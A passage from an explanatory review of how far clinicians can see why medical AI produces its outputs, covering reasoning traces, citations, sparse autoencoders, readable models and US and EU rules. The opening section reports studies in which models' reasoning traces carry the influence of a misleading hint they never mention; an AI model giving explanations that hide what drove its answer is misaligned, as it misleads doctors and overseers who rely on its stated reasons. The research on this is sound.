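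A reasoning trace can carry the influence of something it doesn't mention. Linzmayer and Elhadad took 40 traces from the small DeepSeek model that didn't mention the misleading sentence in the question. They cut the traces off at various points and pasted each beginning onto the same question with that sentence removed. The model became more likely to give the wrong answer as the pasted part grew longer. The probability of a wrong answer typically reached one half about a third of the way through the trace for false claims, and about 70 percent of the way through for bare assertions. This supports Zaman and Srivastava's point that reasoning can help produce an answer without revealing what influenced it.

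The length of a reasoning trace is a poor guide to how much of it affected the answer. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found that reasoning models often settle on an answer well before the trace ends. Stopping them at that point shortened the reasoning by up to 55 percent with almost no loss in performance. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports that removing a single sentence of reasoning rarely changed general-purpose models' answers when they solved mathematics problems or judged the tone of a text. Individual sentences mattered more in models trained to reason by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. Neither result comes from clinical cases. The newest model in the medical studies covered here is GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, and the reasons later models state may be more or less accurate.

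### What citations let a clinician check

Many systems attach sources to an answer, such as a guideline, a journal article or an entry in the patient's chart. If a model recommends fluids and links to a sepsis guideline, a doctor can check whether the guideline exists, is current and supports the recommendation. If the answer cites a lactate of 4.1, the doctor can open the laboratory result. These checks can expose invented references and misread charts, and require no knowledge of the model.

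The doctor still has to judge whether the source fits the patient. The protocol in Adam Hart's hospital called for fluids, but the patient had a dialysis catheter. A list of sources also doesn't show what the model left out, such as a second guideline that disagrees. The chart may also be wrong. Linzmayer and Elhadad point out that staff can copy a mistaken diagnosis from one note to the next until it looks like established history. A link to the latest note would then make the diagnosis look well supported.

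Citations may all look the same to a doctor, but how much they reveal about the model depends partly on when the source entered the process. Some systems search for documents first and give the passages to the model along with the question, so the passages could have affected the answer. In others, the model writes the reference itself, or software looks for a matching source after the answer is finished. A source that software finds this way can't have influenced the answer, even if it fully supports it.

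Even when the passage came first, the model may have answered from what it learned in training rather than from the passage. Jiang and colleagues similarly argue that scoring an explanation against a checklist can verify what it states but not why the model stated it. An engineer could test whether the passage mattered by deleting it and asking again. A changed answer would be evidence that it did, especially if repeated runs gave the same result. If the answer stayed the same, the engineer would face the redundancy problem again, because the model might have learned the same guideline during training.

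## Inspecting the network's features, and building models that can be read

A heat map or a stated reason describes an output but doesn't identify what the values inside the network stand for. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work that out by breaking the network's calculation into parts that a person can understand. Designers can also avoid the problem by building a model that people can read.

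### Sparse autoencoders

A network may represent more features than it has units, so the value of a single unit can be ambiguous. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the first one's internal values as a much longer list, in which nearly every entry is zero. Researchers call the entries features and hope that each has one meaning. The calculation has two steps:

- z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)
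- x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

Here x is the list of values at one layer of the original network, z is the longer list, and x̂ is an attempt to rebuild x from z. Training adjusts the weights (W) and constants (b) to minimize this loss:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|zⱼ|

The first term is the error in rebuilding x. The second grows with the number and strength of active features, and λ sets its weight. Some versions instead keep only the largest entries of z and set the rest to zero.

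In the earlier example, two units represented a pacemaker, a rib fracture and a feeding tube as three arrows. Suppose an autoencoder has learned those arrows and the units' values are (−0.5, 0.87). Multiplying these values by each arrow's coordinates and adding the products gives about −0.5 for the pacemaker, 1 for the fracture and −0.5 for the tube. ReLU turns the negative results into zeros, so z is (0, 1, 0). A person who couldn't interpret the first unit's −0.5 can now see that only the fracture feature is active.

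The autoencoder finds features without naming them. To arrive at a name such as "rib fracture", researchers collect the images that activate a feature most and look for what those images have in common, and they now often use a language model for this. They can test the name by using it to predict which other images will activate the feature.

To find out whether the network uses the feature, researchers remove it and run the rest of the network:

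new x = x − zⱼdⱼ

Here dⱼ is the feature's vector. If the predicted risk of a fracture falls, the feature affected the output for this patient. But this intervention can't confirm that the feature is named correctly, because a feature that responds to the bandages of patients with broken ribs might pass the same test.

### Features in medical images

In *MedSAE*, Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on MedCLIP, a network that learned from chest X-rays and their written reports. MedCLIP summarizes each X-ray in 512 numbers, which the autoencoder rewrites as 8,192 features. Google's medical model MedGemma named the features. The researchers then gave MedGemma each name with a set of X-rays, half of which activated the feature, and asked it to pick out the matching ones.

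Guessing would score 50 percent. For the autoencoder, 21 different names scored above 70 percent, compared with two for MedCLIP's original numbers. The best name scored 82 percent and described severe fluid in the lungs along with trapped air.

This gain is smaller than it looks, because the autoencoder had many more features to name. About 30 percent of them never became active, leaving about 5,700. If the researchers tested all of these, 0.4 percent passed, the same share as for the original numbers. The true share may be higher, because they removed duplicate names. They also measured how widely each feature's correlations were spread over 14 medical findings. The average was equivalent to an even spread over 4.8 findings for the autoencoder and 5.2 for the original numbers, so most features were still far from having one meaning. The same model wrote and graded the names, and no doctor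 checked them.

Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, worked on a larger scale, with 909,873 CT and MRI images. They trained autoencoders on the internal values of two foundation models (large networks that others adapt for many tasks), the biomedical BiomedParse and the general-purpose DINOv3.

Ten features per model recovered 87.8 percent of BiomedParse's AUC on tasks such as recognizing anatomy, and 82.4 percent of DINOv3's. These percentages overstate how much performance was kept, because random guessing has an AUC of 0.5, which is already 55 percent of BiomedParse's 0.907. BiomedParse's AUC fell from 0.907 to about 0.80, so the ten features kept roughly 73 percent of its advantage over chance.

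Wesp and colleagues also used MedGemma to describe each model's 100 clearest features. A separate run of MedGemma then picked the right description from five options for 70 of BiomedParse's features and 83 of DINOv3's, where guessing would average 20. These were the best of several thousand features. The scans excluded disease, so the descriptions cover things like body region and scan type, and the results don't show that a feature can represent a tumor.

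The study used a version of BiomedParse with random weights as a control. An autoencoder could rebuild that network's values almost as well as the trained network's, although the random network's AUC was at most 0.651. Accurate rebuilding is therefore not evidence that the features are meaningful.

### A feature that responds to wording

The most complete medical example concerns how people phrase questions. In *PSF-Med*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) collected 26,850 questions about chest X-rays from Boston, Spain and Vietnam, most of them asking whether a finding was present. GPT-4 reworded the questions, and a second model discarded any version whose correct answer could differ, leaving 92,856 paraphrases. A third model agreed with the second on 91.6 percent of a sample, so some of the remaining paraphrases may differ in meaning.

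In a test of nine models that read images and text, between 3 and 37 percent of paraphrased questions flipped the answer between yes and no, depending on the model and the X-ray collection. Swapping a medical term for a synonym, such as "collapsed lung" for "pneumothorax", flipped 6 to 8 percent of answers. Small changes in framing, such as asking "Is there any sign of X?" instead of "Is there X?", flipped 25 to 35 percent.

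A model's answers can also be consistent because they don't depend on the image. On questions about whether a finding was present, the larger version of MedGemma changed its answers about half as often as the smaller one. But when the researchers replaced the X-ray with a gray rectangle, the larger version gave the same answer to 85 percent of these questions, compared with 66.4 percent for the smaller version. Some agreement is expected, since "no" is often correct and is also a sensible answer for a blank image.

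To find out what changed inside the smaller model, Sadanandan and Behzadan took 158 clear flips and applied an existing sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features to the model's 17th layer. One feature, number 3818, repeatedly changed a lot between the two wordings. It responded to formal language:

| Question | Strength of feature 3818 |
|---|---|
| "Is there radiographic evidence of X?" | 342 |
| "Any evidence of X here?" | 68 |
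| "Is cardiomegaly present?" | 312 |
| "Big heart?" | 23 |

When the feature was active, the model tended to answer more cautiously, so a formal question could get a "no" where a casual one got a "yes". The researchers then reversed the change that rewording had caused in the feature and let the model finish its calculation. On average, this undid 45 percent of the shift between yes and no, and it reversed the answer in 23 of the 158 cases (15 percent). In those 23 cases, the test confirmed that the feature was a cause of the flip. In the others, the feature was at most part of the cause.

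They also tried setting the feature to zero for every question, and compared this with rewriting every question in a standard form:

| Change | Flip rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6% | 78.2% |
| Feature 3818 set to zero | 10.8% | 76.9% |
| Questions rewritten in a standard form | 12.4% | 77.6% |
| Both | 9.2% | 76.1% |

Setting random features to zero had no effect, which is good evidence that feature 3818 matters. But rewriting the questions achieved about two-thirds of the benefit and needs no access to the network. In principle, rewriting should remove every flip, because the model always gives the same answer to identical input. The remaining flips probably came from different names for the same finding or from imperfect rewriting.

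The paper's flip rates are hard to compare because they seem to measure different things. On the Spanish X-rays, the smaller MedGemma's rate is 13.1 percent in one test and 42.4 percent in another. The first is the share of paraphrases that caused a flip, and the second is probably the share of questions with at least one flip. With four paraphrases per question, each with a 13.1 percent chance of a flip, the expected share of such questions is 1 − (1 − 0.131)^4, or 43 percent.

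### Tracing a diagnosis of pre-eclampsia

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku reached a medical answer. They described a pregnant patient to the model and had it name a further symptom a doctor should ask about. Its two most likely answers were visual problems and protein in the urine. Both are signs of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that involves high blood pressure.

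The researchers had trained a relative of the sparse autoencoder, with features that replace the model's own units across many layers. They used it to graph which features strengthened or weakened which others. Features for the patient's symptoms activated features for pre-eclampsia, which activated features for other signs of the condition. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disease, a competing diagnosis, were active at the same time.

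When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, the model's most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, a common symptom of gallbladder disease. This test on the model itself showed that an intermediate diagnosis, which a doctor would recognize as a reason, had affected the output.

But the researchers chose this case because the method worked, and they acknowledge many others that they could not explain satisfactorily. Even simple answers involved a huge number of interacting features, and the published graphs are heavily simplified.

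### Whether single neurons are readable

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because single neurons seemed hopeless to interpret. In late 2026, several of them argued that this had been a mistake. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls two results from 2023. Anthropic rated neurons in a small language model for how well people could understand them, and the median score was 0 out of 14. An OpenAI project that Cammarata started found about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable.

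Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates that about 90 percent of neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative values separately. Another 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. In Cammarata's view, neurons that appear to mix unrelated concepts usually started with one concept and spread to related ones. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

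*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that explanations built from neurons need no more parts than those built from autoencoder features. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), by Shone and Dunlap, who worked at Anthropic, examines what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model responds both to questions about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and to questions about the Gospels. In both cases, the neuron makes the word "John" more likely, either for the program's name or for the author of the fourth Gospel. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less.

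In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire tested whether written descriptions of neurons are accurate. Given a neuron's description, a language model could distinguish text that activates the neuron from random text 95 percent of the time. This test is fairly easy because random text rarely resembles what the neuron responds to. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description. This repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage.

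They also found that removing the weakest 92.2 percent of activations in the layers they tested raised the model's loss by only 2.9 percent. Even a small share of neurons can be a large number, however. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token if the loss may rise by only 2.9 percent. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000.

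Even if every neuron had one clear function, a doctor could not tell from a list of 286,000 functions for each token why a model recommended antibiotics. If 2 percent of those neurons were unexplained, as in Cammarata's lower estimate for a different model, more than 5,700 would be unexplained. Most of the 286,000 may have nothing to do with the medical decision, since the model also has to produce grammatical text. Researchers would still have to find the neurons that matter for this patient and work out how they combine. The new evidence makes that search more promising because researchers may be able to start from the network's own neurons, but none of these studies tested this approach on clinical decisions.

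### Coverage, labels and access

Inspection still covers only a small part of what a medical model computes. Sadanandan and Behzadan studied one layer of one model. An autoencoder also leaves out whatever it fails to reconstruct, and a reconstruction error that is small on average could still contain the detail that determined one patient's result.

Nobody has shown that a typical feature's name is right. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparent brain activity related to emotion. The neuroscientists had run so many statistical tests without correcting for the number that some came out positive by chance. Méloux and colleagues warn that sparse autoencoders, heat maps and even some causal tests can produce plausible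 explanations of networks with random weights. Researchers can guard against this by running the same analysis on an untrained network, as Wesp and colleagues did, and by having doctors test the names on new patients.

All these methods also need the network's internal values. A hospital with the staff can inspect an open model such as MedGemma, but if it rents a commercial model, only the model's owner can look inside. Methods developed on open models also may not work on commercial ones. The blogger testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that outsiders don't know how well the neuron findings carry over to companies' private architectures, but expects at least some to transfer.

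### Points scores and additive models

Points scores such as qSOFA are the simplest readable models. Doctors used to choose the points themselves, but a computer can also fit them to patient records, using only small whole numbers. A points score gives the same points to every value above a cutoff, so a heart rate just over the cutoff counts as much as a dangerously high one.

A generalized additive model replaces the fixed points with a curve for each input:

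g(risk) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

For a yes-or-no outcome, g is usually the inverse of the sigmoid. Each f can have any shape, so risk might rise at both very low and very high temperatures. A doctor can find the patient's temperature on its curve and read off how much it adds. Unlike a Shapley value, this number is part of the model's calculation.

The sum can't capture effects that depend on a combination of inputs, so some versions add terms for selected pairs of inputs, and designers can display these terms as colored grids. The two-input sepsis network from earlier has this form, so an additive model with one pair term, for lactate and heart rate, could replace it without changing any prediction.

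### Pneumonia and asthma

The best-known argument for readable models comes from a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the project. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

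Another team on the project had trained a system that produced readable rules, and one rule was that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern in the records was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Using this pattern to decide whom to send home would have endangered patients with asthma.

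The neural networks had presumably learned that asthma lowers risk, and the researchers knew several ways to correct this. They still rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else might be wrong. For example, pregnant women might also have received more intensive care, which would make them look safer than they were. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but anyone could find the weight for asthma and change it.

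Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, which had 14,199 patients and 46 inputs, and trained an additive model with ten terms for pairs of inputs. They also used a much larger set of records to predict which patients would be back in hospital within 30 days. The table gives the AUCs.

| Model | Death from pneumonia | Return within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
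| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost (boosted model) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Additive model | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pair terms | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The additive models did best on pneumonia, and the version with pair terms tied with the boosted model on hospital readmission. The table doesn't include a neural network, but the old networks had beaten logistic regression by only about 0.02 on this pneumonia dataset, so they would have performed about as well as the best additive model.

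The new model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, and its curves showed other suspicious patterns. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared protective too, possibly because those patients also got care sooner. Patients without a recorded result for one kidney test had a lower risk, probably because doctors hadn't thought they needed the test.

A doctor can remove the asthma term or change it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. But the records can't show how large the increase should be, because they contain few asthma patients who went without intensive care. An edited model may also look less accurate on the old records, in which asthma patients did survive more often. A readable model helps only if someone reads it and recognizes the mistake. The asthma mistake was easy to recognize because every doctor knows that asthma makes lung infections more dangerous.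 A harmful pattern that matches what doctors expect could stay in the model.

Reading a model also takes work. In a more recent project, a team of doctors reviewed a readable model that predicts which patients will return to intensive care within three days, and removed the parts they considered problematic. The final model used 67 of the 169 available variables and had an AUC of only 0.68.

### Concept bottlenecks

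An additive model needs inputs that mean something, and pixels don't. A concept bottleneck model solves this by dividing the work between two models:

- c = g(x)
- y = f(c)

A neural network first turns the image into ratings of medical concepts, such as an enlarged heart. A simple model then calculates the diagnosis from the ratings alone. Suppose the network rates an X-ray 0.9 for an enlarged heart and 0.8 for fluid in the lungs, and the simple model computes the risk of heart failure as sigmoid(2 × heart + 2 × fluid − 3), which gives 0.60. A radiologist who sees no fluid can change the 0.8 to 0, and the risk falls to 0.23.

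Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced these models in 2020. On knee X-rays, their network rated signs such as bone spurs before it graded arthritis, and was about as accurate as an ordinary network. But someone had to label the signs on thousands of training images. The first step also remains opaque, because nobody can say why the network rated a bone spur as it did. The ratings can also carry hidden information. If the network learns to rate images from different hospitals slightly differently, the simple model can use the difference as a shortcut.

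In *CXR-LanIC*, Tang, Zhong and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid the labeling by taking concepts from a network's own features. They trained 100 networks similar to sparse autoencoders on a chest X-ray classifier, selected about 5,000 of the resulting 1.5 million features, and fed them into a logistic regression. Each diagnosis depends on 20 to 50 features. The features don't have names yet, so a radiologist would have to work out what each one represents from the X-rays that activate it most.

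Tang and colleagues call the readable version's accuracy competitive, but the 88 percent average they give is for the original classifier. A more serious problem with the design is that the features are calculated from the radiologist's written report as well as the image, and the correct answers used in training come from the same reports. A model could therefore do well by picking up the radiologist's conclusion, which wouldn't exist yet for a new patient.

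### Whether readable models are less accurate

Rudin argued in 2019 that hospitals rarely have to give up accuracy to use a readable model. When the data are a table of meaningful entries, such as age and blood pressure, and the designers prepare them well, complex models are often no more accurate than simple ones. Rudin also argued that when many different models fit a dataset about equally well, at least one of them is likely to be readable.

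Caruana and colleagues' results support this for tabular data, but the Duke sepsis data are less clear. Each day, the Duke network caught about one more case early than the better of the two regression models did. That is about 370 more a year, which could matter a great deal to patients. But the Duke team didn't report testing an additive model with pair terms, so nobody knows how much of the gap a better readable model would have closed.

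Readable models are harder to build for images. With Wesp and colleagues' ten features, AUC was about 0.11 lower than with the full model. Burns and colleagues' simple model, which predicted race from counts of gray shades, also performed much worse than networks that received the full X-ray. The knee X-rays are a counterexample, perhaps because doctors already grade arthritis by a short list of signs. Designers have no such list when doctors can't say what distinguishes two groups of images, such as retinal photographs of men and women.

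Text poses a similar problem. A model that adds up points for each word is easy to read, but it has trouble distinguishing "fever, no cough" from "cough, no fever". A large language model can use the order of the words, but nobody can follow its calculation.

Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, compares three responses to opacity in medicine: explaining models after the fact, relying on evidence that they are accurate, and building them to be readable. Grote considers the last the most promising, because doctors need to judge whether a model will work for new patients and to combine its output with their own judgment. For images and text, a practical approach is often to have an opaque network extract findings and a readable model combine them. A doctor who doubts the result can't trace how the network decided that a note mentions a fever, but can check the note.

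## What secrecy and the law let clinicians see

A model simple enough to read can still be opaque to a hospital if its owner keeps the details secret. We can tell secrecy from complexity by asking whether someone with full access to the model could answer the clinician's question.

The first version of Epic's sepsis model was based on a weighted sum, so anyone with its weights could list what contributed most to a patient's score. A hospital can't do this if the vendor withholds the weights. For a neural network like Duke's, publishing the weights wouldn't be enough to show clinicians what contributed most to a score.

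Companies have reasons for secrecy. A competitor could copy a product from its weights, and training records may contain private information about patients. But these reasons don't justify hiding everything. The date of the last update, for example, is of little use to a competitor.

Public bodies withhold information too. Medicare, the US health insurance program for older people, is testing AI that helps decide whether to pay for certain treatments. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), the agency in charge sent compliance demands to four of the six AI vendors in the first three months without announcing it. The public found out only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records. In Texas, the AI approved 62 percent of requests, which rose to 84 percent after clinicians reviewed them. These systems help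 decide on payment and don't advise doctors, but the case shows that people can learn a lot about a system's errors without an explanation of its outputs.

### From the base model to the clinician

The table describes a typical arrangement in which one company trains a large language model, a vendor adapts it to recommend treatments, and a hospital connects the product to its records.

| Party | What it knows | What it often doesn't pass on |
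|---|---|---|
| Base-model company | Training text, weights, changes to the model | Nearly all of these |
| Vendor | Its own instructions to the model, any added training data, test results | The instructions, the added data, unfavorable tests |
| Hospital | Alert thresholds, the data it sends to the product, logs of past outputs | Thresholds, missing data, dates of updates |
| Clinician | The output and the patient | |

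Without the training text, the vendor can't trace an answer to the passages that influenced it, and without the weights, it can't inspect the model's features. It can still test the model's answers. The hospital can also test the answers the vendor's product gives, but may not know which base model the product uses.

If a hospital sets the alert threshold at 20 percent, neither a patient with a 19 percent risk nor one with a 2 percent risk triggers an alert. A doctor who sees only alerts can't tell these patients apart, although the software has calculated both risks.

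Version history is the easiest of these things to lose permanently. If a recommendation changes from one month to the next, the cause could be a new base model, new instructions from the vendor or a change in the hospital's data. To find out which, someone has to compare the dates of all three. If the base-model company has deleted the old model, nobody can run the patient's data through it again, and the cause can no longer be determined.

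### The FDA's condition on reviewing the basis

In the United States, software that supports clinical decisions can count as a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration regulates. A 2016 law exempts software that meets four conditions, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency reads them:

- The software doesn't analyze medical images, or signals and patterns from equipment such as heart monitors.
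- It displays, analyzes or prints medical information.
- It supports a health professional's decisions or offers recommendations.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

A vendor that can't meet the last condition, known as Criterion 4, may still sell the product but has to follow the rules for devices, so the criterion is not a general duty to explain.

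For software to meet Criterion 4, the FDA recommends that vendors state its purpose and inputs, and describe in plain language its general method, the data behind it and the results of clinical tests. It recommends this even for complex or proprietary software. A vendor could put all of this on one page that is the same for every patient. The FDA also recommends that each output come with relevant facts about the patient and a note of any missing or unexpected data.

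In one of its invented examples, the FDA goes further and comes close to asking for the grounds of an individual output. The example is a program, trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites, that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. It fails Criterion 4 partly because the clinician can't find out which "key variables" influenced the recommendations. But the guidance isn't binding, and it doesn't specify how a developer should identify the key variables in a neural network or how faithful the account has to be. A list of Shapley values might be enough, although it can hide how the inputs combine.

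The FDA revised the guidance on January 6, 2026, and made a minor correction on January 29. Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* finds that the agency now more explicitly permits software that offers a single recommendation. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules for that software.

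The revision gives less leeway to software for urgent decisions. According to an analysis in the National Law Review, new language under Criterion 4 has the FDA consider how automated the software is and how little time the clinician has. A program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart problems from blood pressure, smoking and similar facts can therefore escape device regulation, but it counts as a device if it predicts the risk for the next 24 hours.

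The FDA also lists sepsis alarms as devices, even those that use a readable points score, because a clinician in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review the basis for an alarm. The maker has to show that a device is reasonably safe and effective for its intended use, which is possible without explaining any individual output. For the kind of alert that Duke's nurses telephone about, the one US rule that comes close to requiring disclosure of the grounds therefore has little effect on what the nurses see.

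### Approving updates in advance

Device makers normally need the FDA's permission for significant changes. Since December 2022, US law has let them get it in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the changes the maker intends, how it will develop and test them, and what risks they carry. If the FDA authorizes the plan, those changes don't need a new application.

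For example, a plan might allow a company to retrain a stroke model on images from new scanners as long as the model still detects 90 percent of strokes. The FDA would know in advance what could change and how the company would test it. However, the retrained model could pass the test but miss strokes in different patients than the old model did, and the plan would not require anyone to explain why.

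The FDA recommends that makers tell users when a device has such a plan and use its labeling to describe the changes. This makes updates less secret but doesn't remove update opacity.

### The US repeal of source attributes

A separate US rule covers the software hospitals use for health records. Since January 2025, certified software with a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, has had to give users 31 facts about the tool, called source attributes. Nonalgorithmic reports that these include who built and funded the tool, what data it was trained on, how well it performs, and its known risks. Certification is voluntary, but more than 96 percent of US hospitals use certified software, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

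All of this information is the same for every patient, so it doesn't reveal the grounds for any single output. It can still help people find problems. For example, a hospital that learns a sepsis model's training data included antibiotic orders can ask whether the model is merely detecting that doctors already suspect sepsis.

In October 2026, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) repealed the requirement. The proposed version of ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* would have removed 34 of the program's 60 certification criteria. Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that the final rule removes only 14, but also drops the source attributes and the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools. Most of the rule takes effect on December 28, 2026, according to the Government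 Accountability Office's report to Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*.

According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC's reasons were that clinicians rarely opened this information while treating patients, that compliance was expensive, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination in health care. The government expects to save $1.55 billion from the entire rule, so that figure doesn't show the cost of the source attributes alone.

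Most commenters on the proposal to remove the source attributes opposed it. Some argued that the attributes were read mainly by the hospital staff who choose and monitor software. This is a good reply to ONC's first reason, because a nurse can benefit from a purchasing committee's decision without reading the document it was based on. Hospitals can still demand the same facts in their contracts, though small hospitals may have little power to insist.

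### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats AI in a medical device as high-risk if an outside body must assess the device before it goes on sale. This category includes most software that helps diagnose patients or choose their treatment.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for the organizations that use them, such as hospitals, to interpret the outputs. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and any changes the maker has planned. They must also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its outputs, but only "where applicable". A maker could therefore argue that this requirement doesn't apply to a system without that ability.

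Under Article 14, on human oversight, the people in charge of a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its outputs correctly, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself) and override the system. A doctor with good performance data and the authority to disagree could arguably do all this without knowing the grounds for a score.

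Article 86 gives people a right to have the organization that used an AI system explain the system's role in some individual decisions and the main elements of those decisions. The right covers only systems on a separate list in the Act, and being a medical device doesn't put a system on it. The list does include emergency triage software. Even then, a hospital might satisfy the article by saying, for example, that staff relied on a low risk score and the patient's normal blood pressure, without explaining why the score was low.

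The Act originally gave makers of medical devices until August 2, 2027, to comply with the high-risk rules. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing that deadline to August 2, 2028, at the latest. On either timetable, Articles 13 and 14 don't yet bind these makers in December 2026.

| Rule | General information and performance data | Grounds of an individual output |
|---|---|---|
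| FDA's Criterion 4 | Recommended for software that seeks an exemption | Key variables, in one example |
| Change control plans | Required for the planned changes | No |
| US source attributes, until December 28, 2026 | Required | No |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Required | Only help with interpretation |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Enough for effective oversight | Not expressly |
| AI Act, Article 86 | No | Main elements of the hospital's decision, for listed systems |

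### What staff and patients in Geneva asked for

These rules mostly require general information, but a study at Geneva University Hospitals suggests that staff and patients want something else. For *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026), Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues held six one-hour workshops with a panel of 31 people, including health professionals, software developers, patients and medical students. In one workshop, participants sorted possible requirements into essential, useful and accessory, regardless of feasibility.

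| Requirement | Share who called it essential |
|---|---|
| Human review of an automated decision | 84% |
| An explanation of the determining factors | 68% |
| The model's confidence | 68% |
| Documentation of the training data | 68% |
| Notice that AI is in use | 60% |
| Reports on performance and bias | 32% |
| An account of how the model works in general | 24% |

Nearly three times as many participants wanted to know the factors behind a decision as wanted to know the general workings. However, every percentage is a multiple of four, so probably only 25 people voted, and the gap between human review and the determining factors would be four votes. The participants were also volunteers with an interest in AI.

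Participants also rated, from 1 to 10, how much transparency they would need before accepting AI in five situations. They did this before and after a briefing of up to 20 minutes on what explanation methods can and can't do. After the briefing, average ratings ranged from 6.5 for a public chatbot to 7.7 for treatment recommendations, with diagnosis practically tied with treatment. The need for an explanation of the determining factors was highest for triage, at 9.0. Performance reports did much better on this scale than in the sorting exercise, averaging 8.1, so participants evidently didn't consider them unimportant.

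On average, the briefing hardly changed the ratings, and the rating for determining factors rose by only 0.04. Bjelogrlic and colleagues conclude that teaching people about AI is no substitute for building transparency into the system, though they acknowledge that a longer course might have had more effect. Participants kept asking for information that current methods often can't reliably provide for neural networks.

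### Telling patients that AI took part

In a Michigan Law Review note, *Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose*, Rodriguez (2026) proposes a duty that doesn't depend on solving this problem. Doctors would have to tell patients when AI played a meaningful part in a diagnosis or treatment decision. They wouldn't have to explain how the AI worked, and patients wouldn't gain a veto or a right to care without AI.

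The argument relies on *Canterbury v. Spence*, a US case in which the court held that doctors must disclose what a reasonable patient would consider important. Courts already treat a change of surgeon, a trainee's involvement or an outside doctor's reading of a scan as relevant to a patient's choice. Rodriguez argues that a patient has the same interest in knowing that software helped to rule out a tumor. The software's opacity strengthens the case for disclosure, because patients usually assume their doctor could explain the judgment if asked.

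It is hard to say when software becomes a meaningful participant. Many radiology departments use programs that only change the order in which doctors read scans, yet a delay can affect a patient's outcome. If hospitals disclosed every such program, the notice might appear on every consent form and tell patients very little. The comparison with surgeons is also imperfect. A patient who learns that a trainee will operate can often refuse, but this proposal doesn't guarantee an alternative. A patient could still ask for a second opinion, though someone in septic shock may be unable to.

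The Geneva panel was similarly divided. Most participants considered it essential to tell people when AI is in use, but the panel rejected a proposal to record AI's involvement in the patient's prescription or care plan.

### Explaining what went wrong

Patients have a stronger claim to an explanation after they have been harmed. In England, the duty of candour requires healthcare providers to tell a patient about a serious safety incident, apologize and give an account of the known facts. *Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care* (Ibrahim and Hudson, 2026) argues that opaque AI can prevent clinicians from doing this properly.

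In a hypothetical case, a 58-year-old woman arrives at an emergency department tired and slightly confused. An AI system rates her risk of sepsis as low, which delays a senior doctor's review, and hours later she goes into septic shock. The system relied heavily on a fast heart rate as a sign of sepsis, but she had been taking beta-blockers, which slow the heart. Investigators can't find out why the system gave so little weight to her confusion, and the vendor refuses to disclose the model's structure or weights.

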